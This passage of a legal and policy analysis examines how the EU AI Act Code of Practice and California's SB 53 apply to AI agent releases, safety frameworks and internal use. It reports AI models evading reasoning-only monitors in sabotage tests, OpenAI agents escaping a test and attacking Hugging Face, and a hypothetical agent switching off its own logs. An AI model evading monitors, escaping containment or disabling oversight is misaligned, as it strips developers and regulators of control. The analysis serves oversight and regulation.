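For each of the four specified risks, the developer must have defined measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one higher than any the model has reached. A signatory whose model reaches the top tier in its framework therefore has to define a higher one. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by ptd, GPT-6.2 Astra meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, as GPT-6 Astra did.

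Measure 4.1 also requires the safety margin, which must allow for the chance that people get around safeguards, and for capabilities that were missed or that emerge later. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, but the developer must explain it in the Model Report.

METR's example tier for cyber offence starts at eight-hour hacking challenges. Suppose a developer sets its own limit at six hours, and its testers find that the agent can complete five-hour challenges with the shipped scaffold. An outside team then builds a better scaffold, and with it the same model completes seven-hour challenges.

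The developer should base its decision on seven, because the outside team's scaffold shows what a skilled attacker could do with the same model. The agent hasn't reached the tier, but it has used up the margin, so the developer can't treat the risk as acceptable yet.

The Model Report must give the AI Office evidence as well as a conclusion. It must explain how the testers elicited the model's abilities, compare the model's scores across versions and test settings, and include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. For the September agent, one sample could be the log of an entire eight-hour session.

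### Safeguards for agents

Safeguards must hold up when people try to defeat them. One of the examples in Measure 5.1, point 7, is written specifically for agents. It refers to techniques for safe "ecosystems" of AI agents and mentions model identifications, specialised communication protocols and incident monitoring tools.

An identifier could be a signed label on each request the September agent sends, so that a website can recognise the agent and report misuse to the developer. A communication protocol could limit helpers to a fixed set of messages, making it harder for one helper to pass on instructions it picked up from a malicious page. A monitoring tool could record the actions of the agent and all its helpers and raise an alarm when the combined pattern looks like an attack.

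These measures work best when many companies adopt them, since a label does little if websites don't check it. For a September launch, the developer would probably rely more on the Code's general examples, such as filtering inputs and outputs or giving vetted customers access first. It could also isolate the code the agent runs and require a person's approval before the agent sends messages or spends money.

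In some of OpenAI's sabotage and sandbox tests, which ptd quotes, GPT-6.2 models evaded monitors more often than earlier models did when the monitors read only the models' reasoning. Successful evasions were rare when the monitor saw the full record of what the model wrote and did. A developer that relies on monitoring to call a risk acceptable should therefore test the same kind of monitor that it will run after launch.

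The developer also has to check which products a safeguard protects. An approval step built into the September agent doesn't protect the downstream company's agent, which has its own scaffold. If the acceptance decision depends on that step, the decision holds only for the developer's own product. To cover API customers, the developer would need a safeguard they can't leave out, such as a filter on its own servers, or limits on who can use the model with powerful tools.

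## Deciding whether an agent release needs a new report under SB 53

The question is narrower under SB 53 than under the EU AI Act. The developer must publish a new transparency report for the September agent only if the agent contains a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. SB 53 has no category for AI systems or agents, so the answer depends on what qualifies as a model and as a modification under the statute.

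### Is the scaffold part of the model?

In the text that AGORA reproduces, SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based system with some level of autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The AI Act defines an AI *system* in almost the same words. On SB 53's definition alone, the whole September agent, including its browser and control loop, could be a "model".

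SB 53 defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. Both definitions cover things a company trains, and an agent's control loop is not trained.

The definition of "deploy" supports the same reading. Deploying a frontier model means making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A scaffold is clearly "other software", and the list separates combination from modification. Elsewhere in the statute, unauthorised modification refers to changes to the weights.

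A court could still take a broader view. The act requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which include warning the public about models that commit cyberattacks or crimes without meaningful human oversight. A scaffold often makes that possible. But the narrow reading fits the words better, and California lawmakers have used broader words when they wanted to. The state's law on disclosing training data applies to a substantial modification of a generative AI "system or service", according to the legislative digest on CalMatters' website.

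### Training a model to be an agent

Because the compute total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and "other material modifications", agent training can turn an ordinary model into a frontier model. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, and then spends another 2 × 10^25 teaching it to use tools:

9 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26 operations

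The company now has a new frontier model and must publish a transparency report when it deploys the agent. If it had achieved the same results by improving the scaffold, without extra training, it would not need to publish a new report.

In the running example, the March model was already well over the threshold, so the counting rule does not affect the outcome. The rule also gives no figure for a *substantial* modification, though it suggests that lawmakers thought of modifications as using computing power.

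A company that retrains someone else's model becomes a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold is a third of the computing power used to train the original model, so for the March model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, it is also 10^26. For a model trained with 6 × 10^26 operations, the EU threshold would double to 2 × 10^26, while California's would stay the same.

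### Deployment, and harm done with other software

Selling the September agent counts as deploying the model inside it, because customers use the model through the agent. Offering the model through an API also counts. Giving the agent to outside evaluators in August would not count, because the definition excludes access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A preview for 500 paying customers is harder to classify. The developer might call it a test, but the customers would be using the agent for their own work, so a careful developer would publish its report before the preview.

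The definition of catastrophic risk covers tools more clearly. It excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". For example, if a water company uses an agent to summarise maintenance logs, and a bug in the scheduling software running alongside it shuts down the pumps, the model contributed nothing to that harm. If the model had chosen the commands that shut down the pumps, it would have contributed materially, even though a tool carried them out.

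A developer assessing catastrophic risk therefore has to consider the software that customers will connect to its model. Yet under SB 53, new tools can increase a model's catastrophic risk without obliging the developer to tell the public anything new.

### Who decides what is substantial

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large frontier developers to describe the test for substantial modification in their frontier AI frameworks, according to the codified text on Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

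So large developers write their own test for when they have to report, but not every test they could write would be valid. The duty to publish a report applies to "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", with no reference to the framework. It also applies to smaller frontier developers, which don't need a framework, so "substantially modified" must have a meaning that doesn't depend on one. If a large developer wrote that only complete retraining counts as substantial, the attorney general could argue that the company had misread the statute. The company would answer that lawmakers deliberately left the judgement to it.

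No agency has the power to settle by regulation what "substantially modified" means. The Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations to the legislature, but only about which models and companies the law covers. The Office of Emergency Services can make rules only about incident reporting. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the bill covered, but not the meaning of "substantially modified", and lawmakers removed that power, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). A binding answer would have to come from a court or a new law.

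A developer can also change its own test. It has 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version with a justification. On a literal reading, it could narrow its test on 1 September, launch the agent without a report on 14 September, and publish the narrower test on 1 October. The statute doesn't clearly rule this out, but it would look bad, and the attorney general could argue that the previously published version still bound the company until 1 October.

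### What the companies have written

OpenAI and xAI have both published frameworks that bear on the question, and neither contains a test for "substantially modified".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May 2026, covers both SB 53 and the EU's Code. Under the framework, one report serves as both the Code's Model Report and California's transparency report. OpenAI commits to update that report if the basis for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined. Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a serious incident, and cases where "the model's use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk".

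These examples go beyond retraining. Putting a released model into a new OpenAI agent would integrate it into OpenAI's systems, so the rule could apply even if the weights stayed the same. The rule fits a customer-built agent less naturally, though that agent might count as a change in the model's use.

But OpenAI limits this commitment to models that are subject to the EU AI Act. Even a model on sale in both the EU and California, which the commitment covers, may not get a new public report when OpenAI launches an agent on it. OpenAI treats the two reports as one, but the Model Report goes to the AI Office. OpenAI promises to publish details of its assessments in system cards (the safety documents that companies release with their models) or other reporting "when a model launches", and the launch of an agent on an existing model may not count as a model launch.

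OpenAI's six-month check has an exception for unchanged models that mentions only capabilities, while the Code's exception also mentions propensities and affordances. This gap matters for agents because a company that regards a browser as an affordance could conclude that adding one does not change the model's capabilities.

xAI (2025) declared in its framework of 30 December 2025 that the document complied with SB 53, and copied the law's definition of catastrophic risk into a footnote. It offered no way of deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The nearest thing was a promise to update the framework itself "before major new capabilities are launched". Benchmark results were among the things xAI "may" publish, on new major releases.

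The current version, which took effect on 30 June 2026, is more specific. xAI (2026) commits to a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. It may also run smaller evaluations at trigger points such as the release of an updated model, a serious incident, or an integration into xAI's systems that materially increases risk. The last example follows OpenAI's wording almost exactly. xAI also accepts that scaffolds matter, writing that frontier models in "agentic harnesses" can already give meaningful help with cyberattacks. But evaluating at the trigger points is optional, and xAI does not promise to publish the resulting evaluation or updated evaluation report.

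On 19 December 2025, Anthropic announced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The announcement describes the risks the framework covers and its tiers for evaluating capabilities, but not how Anthropic decides whether a modification is substantial. In the same post, Anthropic proposes a federal law under which companies would update their system cards "if models are substantially modified", but does not define the phrase.

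Google and Meta both had voluntary frameworks before SB 53 existed. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April 2026, addresses severe risks from "the high-impact capabilities of frontier AI models". The previous version, from September 2025, set its capability levels for "frontier AI models or systems", according to excerpts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). On its website, Google DeepMind describes protocols for detecting when a model reaches such a level at any point in its lifecycle. A scaffold that raised an old model to a new level could therefore trigger Google's process. But reaching a level leads to a plan for safeguards, and a company can add safeguards without publishing a report.

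The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* as version 1.1, dated 14 July 2025, eleven weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. METR's excerpts show that Meta sets its thresholds by how far a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic threat. This measure of danger could in principle take tools into account, but it doesn't establish when to publish a report.

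These documents suggest that SB 53 has not produced clear, comparable triggers for new reports. OpenAI's and xAI's lists recognise that integrations can matter as well as retraining, which is more than the statute requires on its narrow reading. But a list of examples for EU reports, or of optional occasions for testing, doesn't show whether the September agent would get a California report. The statute requires large developers to describe how they make that decision, so a framework that omits it may not comply, and the attorney general can seek penalties for noncompliance.

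### The September agent

The developer gave the March model a little extra training before launching its agent. That training is a modification, since SB 53 lists fine-tuning among the ways to modify a model. The test in the developer's framework determines whether the modification is substantial.

Suppose the extra training took 6 × 10^23 operations, or 0.2% of the original 3 × 10^26. In March, with few tools, the model could solve hacking challenges that take a human expert three hours. In the new scaffold it manages seven-hour challenges. The old weights in the same scaffold manage six-hour ones. Three tests that a company might plausibly write would give different answers:

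| Test in the developer's framework | Agent with the extra training | Same agent on the March weights |
|---|---|---|
| Any further training of a released model is substantial | New report | No new report |
| Further training is substantial above 1% of the original compute | No new report | No new report |
| Any change, tools included, is substantial if it lifts a score for a dangerous ability by half or more | New report | New report |

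The test based on a share of compute works worst here. It would not require a report for either release, although the model can now handle challenges at least twice as long. The test that counts any training would require a report for the first release, but for a poor reason, since most of the improvement came from the scaffold. It would also require a report for every trivial patch. The test based on scores tracks the danger best, but it works only if the developer evaluates the agent with its tools.

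If there was no extra training, the developer has a good argument under the statute that it need not publish a new transparency report. The model is the one it deployed in March, and the browser, helper agents and eight-hour sessions come from separate software. The same argument would cover a developer that removed a filter for dangerous requests, if the filter was a separate program, though other duties might prevent the removal.

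The argument fails if the developer's framework has a broader test for substantial modifications. SB 53 requires developers to comply with their frameworks, so a company that has promised in its framework to treat major new tools as substantial modifications must do so.

Even without a new report, continuing to rely on the March report could violate SB 53, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose the company stated in the March report that the model can't carry out an attack because a person has to run every command. If the company still points customers to that statement after launching an agent that runs its own commands, it is arguably misleading them. SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, but this exception would protect the statement made in March much better than its repetition in September.

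### The downstream company's agent

The downstream company almost certainly owes no report, because it trains no models and so isn't a frontier developer. Although it makes the March model available to its own customers, the statute regulates deployment only by frontier developers. A bank with $50 billion in revenue that built a powerful agent on the API would be in the same position as a start-up.

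The developer doesn't owe a report for that agent either. It deployed the March model for combination with other software, and its March report covered that deployment. If it later learns that the downstream company's tools make the model much better at cyberattacks, it still hasn't modified its own model. Under the Code, though, the same discovery could oblige the developer to reassess the model within a reasonable time.

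The public therefore gets no report on this agent. The March report would at least list any generally applicable restrictions on how customers may use the model, such as a ban on connecting it to industrial control systems.

The question is harder if the developer's subsidiary builds and sells the September agent. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue in determining whether a frontier developer is large, but it doesn't make an affiliate a frontier developer. The developer could argue that it changed nothing and that the subsidiary trained nothing. If the developer had retrained the model for the subsidiary, a court would probably treat the sale to customers as the developer's own deployment, made through a company it controls. The text leaves room for dispute because it doesn't define "third party".

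### What the report must contain

A transparency report has two layers. Every frontier developer must publish:

- its website and a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages and types of output the model supports;
- its intended uses, and any generally applicable restrictions on use.

A large frontier developer must also summarize in the report its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much third-party evaluators took part, and other steps it took under its framework. It can include all this in a system card. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

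The list has no entries specific to agents, such as tools, session length or how closely a person must supervise the model. The developer could cover these under intended uses, by writing that the model works for up to eight hours with a browser and code execution. It could also report the uses it forbids, such as sending payments without approval. The summary of assessments would be the most useful part if it stated whether testers had used the same tools that customers get.

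SB 53 doesn't guarantee that the developer ran new tests with tools. The report summarises assessments that the developer made under its own framework, and the law doesn't specify any tests. If the framework doesn't call for new tests with tools, a September report could largely repeat the March findings. The Assembly committee described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach" and noted that it prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures.

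The two laws differ on almost every point that matters to the September launch:

| | Updating the Model Report under the Code | New transparency report under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reasonable grounds to believe that the last safety justification is materially undermined. New tools can be enough. There is also a six-month update for the most capable models. | Deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model. New tools alone probably don't count unless the developer's framework includes them. |
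| Who decides | The developer at first, though the AI Office can challenge it | The developer, using a test it writes and publishes, though the attorney general can sue |
| Timing | For a deliberate change, a full assessment before launch, with the report due within five business days of internal approval | Before the launch or at the same moment |
| Audience | The AI Office, with a public summary in some cases | Everyone, on the developer's website |
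| Contents | A full justification with test results and samples | Basic facts about the model, plus summaries of risk assessments from large developers |

A developer that sells in both the EU and California could have to send the AI Office a long document about its agent without having to publish anything in California. The reverse is also possible. If its framework treats all further training as substantial, a minor retraining would require a public report in California, but the developer's EU justification would still hold.

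### Should companies set their own trigger?

The main argument for a flexible trigger is that lawmakers would probably have written a bad fixed one. The obvious choice was a share of training compute, which is easy to measure but does not account for scaffolds. A fixed list of tools would have gone out of date quickly. In late 2025 a legislator might have listed web browsing, which is now routine, and missed the ability to start helper agents. Companies also change their models often, and a rule that covered every change would make the important reports hard to find among the trivial ones.

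Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, argues for flexible, lightweight standards that can adapt as a consensus on best practice emerges. It also points out that the law stops companies from quietly abandoning practices they had adopted voluntarily. This is true of publishing transparency reports, since a company that used to publish system cards by choice now has to publish something for each new frontier model.

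If a company also publishes its test, journalists and competitors can compare it with other companies' tests, employees can tell when the company is breaking it, and the attorney general has something definite to enforce.

This assumes that companies publish a test, and the frameworks from OpenAI and xAI suggest that they may not. Companies have little reason to, because a precise test can force them to report at an inconvenient time and exposes them to penalties if they don't, which a vague test rarely does. In its findings, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but tests that each company writes for itself are neither standardized nor objective.

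Vague wording can work in a company's favour, as an early dispute over SB 53 showed. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this and said the wording of its own safety framework was ambiguous. The dispute was about the company's safeguards, not the trigger for a new report, but a company could make the same defence about an unclear definition of "substantially modified".

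Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticizes SB 53 more broadly. It scores the law against ten principles for governing AI, finds only partial or vague alignment, and concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intent" where verified compliance is needed. Even that may be generous for the reporting trigger, since a framework with no test for when a new report is due doesn't disclose the company's intent. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google's update, finds improvements but also continued reliance on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

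The flexible trigger is defensible, but its weakness is that nobody has made companies define when it applies. The attorney general could take the position that a framework without a usable test does not comply, which would need no new law. Lawmakers could go further and set a minimum, for example by treating any release that first lets a model run code or work for hours without approval as substantial. Companies could still set stricter tests.

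For the developer in the running example, the easiest course is to publish a report with the September agent whether or not SB 53 requires one. The Code will probably require it to test the agent with its tools anyway, so the additional work is mostly writing summaries. SB 53 encourages disclosures that go beyond the minimum. A voluntary report would still have to be accurate, because the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to it.

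## Checking an agent release against the developer's own safety framework

The developer may not need a new transparency report for the September agent, but it still has to follow its own frontier AI framework, whether or not the model is "substantially modified". Releasing a model as an agent can break a commitment that releasing it as a chatbot did not, so the developer should reread its framework before the launch.

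### How a promise becomes a duty

The text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which mitigations it applies, and how it reviews both before deploying a model. SB 53 sets no capability threshold of its own and lists no required safeguards, leaving the substance to the company.

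A company whose safety framework doesn't promise to monitor its agents would not violate the framework by leaving them unmonitored. But if the framework promised to monitor every session longer than an hour and the company then launched an agent without the monitor, California's attorney general could seek a penalty even if nobody was harmed.

SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about how a developer manages that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading people about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. If the company in the example wrote in its system card that it had followed its framework, it would have broken a promise and then made a false statement about it.

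The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith covers only statements. A company that honestly misread its framework might escape liability for wrongly claiming to comply with it, but it would still have failed to comply.

Companies must review the framework at least once a year. They can change their commitments without anyone approving the change or its justification, but they must publish and justify material changes within 30 days.

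Penalties under SB 53 depend on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. The attorney general can seek them when a large developer fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its framework. SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations, so launching an agent without a promised safeguard might be one violation or, on an aggressive reading, one for every day of sales. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with up to 3% of turnover under the AI Act.

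Outsiders often can't tell whether a company kept a promise about its internal testing. SB 53 therefore protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they report a violation of the law to the attorney general, even if the violation poses no immediate danger.

The EU's Code relies more on companies checking themselves. Under Measure 1.3, a signatory must assess its framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its adherence to it, has been materially undermined. The assessment covers any departures from the framework and the reasons for them, and the signatory must plan remedies if more departures are likely. The assessment for the March model is due by March 2027, but the September agent could require an earlier one if, for example, it made a safeguard much less effective.

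### Reading a framework with an agent in mind

The reader first searches the framework for clauses that mention autonomy, tools or deployment, including phrases such as "without human intervention". For each clause, the reader works out whether a safeguard or launch decision depends on it, then compares the clause with what the company has published about the agent, usually in a system card.

The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI designates as its framework for SB 53, sorts the risks of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control into three tiers each.

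| Clause in OpenAI's framework | What depends on it | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tier 3 includes a "tool-augmented model" that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help | Whether OpenAI accepts the remaining risk | Attack tests with all the agent's tools and no human help |
| Weapons tier 3 includes a model that, connected to tools and equipment, can make a biological threat without human help | Whether OpenAI accepts the remaining risk | Tests with laboratory tools, or an explanation of why the agent can't reach any |
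| Loss-of-control tier 3 covers a model that works autonomously for extended periods and can evade monitoring | The same, though OpenAI calls most of these tiers "exploratory" | Long unsupervised runs, with tests of the monitors |
| Mitigations take account of a model's "release and distribution strategy" | The choice of safeguards | A description of the safeguards in the agent itself |

The second column is the hardest to fill in. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI committed to different mitigations for each tier. But OpenAI's section on safety mitigations doesn't name measures for particular tiers, and says only that OpenAI tailors them "as appropriate". A reader could therefore establish that an agent had reached tier 3 and still not know which safeguard to look for.

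OpenAI's clause on testing is more useful. It treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolds keep improving. That would be hard to reconcile with a claim that a new agent is below a tier because the model scored badly months earlier without tools.

Suppose the developer in the running example promised extra monitoring for "any model with advanced hacking skills that can work for hours without supervision". In March it sold the model mainly for chat and assumed the second condition didn't apply. The September agent works for eight hours at a time, so the developer must have that monitoring running by launch day. The March model may already have met the condition, since API customers could have let it run unsupervised. If the promise had covered only "new models", the developer could argue that it didn't apply to the agent.

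The downstream company has no framework to follow. Its customers benefit from the developer's promises only where those promises also cover use through the API.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, more than two months before Newsom signed SB 53, so OpenAI's safety promises were still voluntary. The product could browse the web, run code and work with a user's email and files. OpenAI trained the underlying model to use these tools together and published a system card for the product.

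In the card, OpenAI treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the voluntary policy it used to rate dangerous abilities. A model at that level could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but as a precaution it applied the stricter safeguards that went with the rating, including training the model to refuse dangerous requests and running automated monitors on its output.

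Other protections addressed risks from the agent's tools. The agent asked for permission before consequential actions such as purchases, and on some sensitive sites the user had to watch it work. OpenAI also launched it without memory, to reduce the risk that malicious web pages would trick it into leaking private information.

On the public evidence, ChatGPT agent passes the check. The High rating triggered safeguards, and the system card describes both. The case shows that a company can treat the launch of a product with tools as a reason for stricter protection, but not what OpenAI would have done if it had put an existing model in a new scaffold with no extra training.

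OpenAI writes in its SB 53 framework that it has taken this kind of precaution, treating models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. But it presents this as an example of past practice, which is weaker than a promise to do it again.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for coding agents, in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The model was new and had its own system card, so the dispute that followed was only about whether OpenAI had kept its promises.

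According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first launch that the company treated as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI again lacked definitive evidence that the model reached that level but couldn't rule it out, so it added layered safeguards to stop attackers from misusing the model.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, complained about a different set of safeguards, meant to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework required these safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that the High rating triggered this requirement and that OpenAI appeared not to have put the safeguards in place.

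OpenAI replied that GPT-5.3-Codex needed them only if high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. It had explained this reading in the system card to clarify wording it called ambiguous. It said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations, which test related abilities, and that internal experts had confirmed this.

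If the Midas Project read the clause correctly, OpenAI probably broke its promise, since its defence was that it didn't need the safeguards. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI's honest belief in its own reading wouldn't settle the matter, because the good-faith exemption doesn't cover failure to follow a framework. A court might borrow the contract law rule that ambiguous terms are read against whoever wrote them, but no court has ruled on how to read a framework.

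If OpenAI's reading is correct, the case depends on its evidence about autonomy, which was thin. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also advertised GPT-5.3-Codex in the system card as able to take on "long-running tasks". That isn't quite the same as working independently, because a user can steer the model during such tasks, but users don't have to steer it.

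OpenAI was also more cautious about cybersecurity than about autonomy. It couldn't rule out that the model had reached the High level in cybersecurity, so it assumed that it had. It had no conclusive measurement of autonomy either, but it relied on proxies and expert judgement to conclude that the model fell short. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have had to add the safeguards even on its own reading of the clause.

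SB 53 lets a company change its framework, but OpenAI clarified the clause in a system card, which isn't a revised framework. If "in conjunction with" added a new condition, the change was arguably material, and OpenAI had 30 days to publish the revised framework with a justification. OpenAI would answer that it only explained what the clause already meant.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but wouldn't confirm or deny any investigation. No public action on this complaint appears to have followed by early December 2026.

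### A second complaint and a state lawsuit

In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. According to Forlini, OpenAI's newer framework calls for a tier rating for each new model in each risk category. The company had published no such ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It had rated GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

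OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

This complaint has a firmer basis in the statute than the first, because a large developer's transparency report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. If OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra for loss of control under that framework, it should have published a summary. If it did no such assessment, it may have broken the framework. Its best defence is probably that it promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". If each release counted as one violation, the state could collect at most $3 million.

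California has since investigated OpenAI on other grounds, over an incident in July in which experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the state said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly.

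California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its testing and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53 prohibits much the same conduct, but the complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance rules. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a forum post that summarizes the claims, lists none under SB 53.

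The remedies may explain the choice. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. At that rate, 400 violations by one defendant would equal a single maximum penalty under SB 53. But the state also wants court orders to stop the practices, the return of improperly obtained money and the surrender of profits, while SB 53's enforcement section provides only for penalties. Under the older laws, the state also does not have to prove which clause of a framework applied to a particular test. SB 53 expressly preserves remedies under other laws, so a company that words its framework carefully can still be sued over its other safety claims.

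### Does the law reward vague promises?

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to" the companies "to choose what the rules are". They therefore have the same reason to be vague about safeguards as about what triggers a new report.

The frameworks show some signs of this. OpenAI published its current one in May, about three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI says this document meets "baseline legal requirements" and keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go further. Anthropic had already separated its SB 53 framework from its voluntary policy. This split lets a company put its more ambitious promises in a document that SB 53 doesn't directly require it to follow, though the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies to both. Even in the binding document, OpenAI relies partly on "holistic judgment"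 to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and it would be hard to show that the company had breached that standard.

It is harder to show that SB 53 caused the vagueness. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones and to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the index found OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped such promises. Anthropic made its commitments in its voluntary policy, where the risk of an SB 53 penalty was small, so competition is a more likely explanation for its retreat.

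Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it strong. He said he had worked with Newsom on a bill that the governor would sign and that would be "meaningful and impactful". That is a reasonable defence, because Newsom had vetoed Wiener's more demanding bill a year earlier. Wiener also said he doesn't consider the work finished.

The text is a better defence because it requires a framework to describe how the company defines its thresholds and applies mitigations, so one that is empty on these points doesn't comply. Publication also helps, because it allowed the Midas Project to build both complaints by comparing OpenAI's published promises with its published results. Without a binding framework, OpenAI could have dismissed the complaints as criticism of a voluntary policy. But the state has so far taken no public action on either complaint, and the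 promises have little legal force without enforcement.

In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Constantin (2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*) notes that the company had opposed the law.

One useful amendment would require companies to name the test that decides whether each safeguard applies. The developer in the running example could replace "long-range autonomy" with a rule that extra monitoring starts when its agent, using the scaffold that customers get, succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Both the developer and an outside evaluator could then check the September agent against that threshold before launch. A company that voluntarily adds such a clause takes on more legal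 risk than a competitor that stays vague, which is a good reason to require it of every large developer.

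## Agents tested or used inside the company

The developer runs the September agent for months before customers get it. In June and July, its testers try the agent on practice networks, partly with new weights that no customer has used. In August, several hundred of its engineers start using it to write code. An agent can do damage at this stage too, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all found in 2026. SB 53 expressly addresses internal use, but the AI Act doesn't, and lawyers disagree about how much of the testing and use from June to August the Act covers.

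### Internal use under SB 53

SB 53 applies from the start of training, even if the company never sells the model. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so it can include risks from a prototype that never leaves the company.

Two of the ten subjects in a large developer's framework concern internal use. The company must explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. For example, an agent that maintains the company's monitoring software might be able to switch off its own logs. The company must also explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

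SB 53 doesn't define "extensively". Several hundred engineers letting the agent change the company's code all day would probably count as extensive use, unlike ten testers working on an isolated network for a week. If the engineers' use does count, the developer has to follow its review process before August, weeks ahead of the launch.

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and communicate to the Office in writing. The summaries are confidential. If the developer reports at the end of each quarter and assesses its own use of the agent in July, the Office could receive the summary on 30 September, 16 days after a launch on 14 September.

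The summary gives the state information about models that no customer has seen, but the company designs the assessment, and the threshold for catastrophic risk is high. If the agent broke into a supplier's server and copied some records, the damage would almost certainly be far below $1 billion, so the company could leave the episode out of its summary unless the episode pointed to a much larger danger.

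It is also unclear whether testing counts as "internal use". A developer could argue that testing is part of development, and that it has to provide summaries only for what its engineers did in August. Since the definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from development, a careful developer would cover both in its summaries.

### The EU exemption for research and testing

Under Article 2(8), the AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development work on AI systems or models before they reach the market or enter service. Article 3(63) also excludes models still in research or prototyping from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. Together, these provisions support a "market reading", under which a provider's model duties begin when it first supplies the model to others in the EU.

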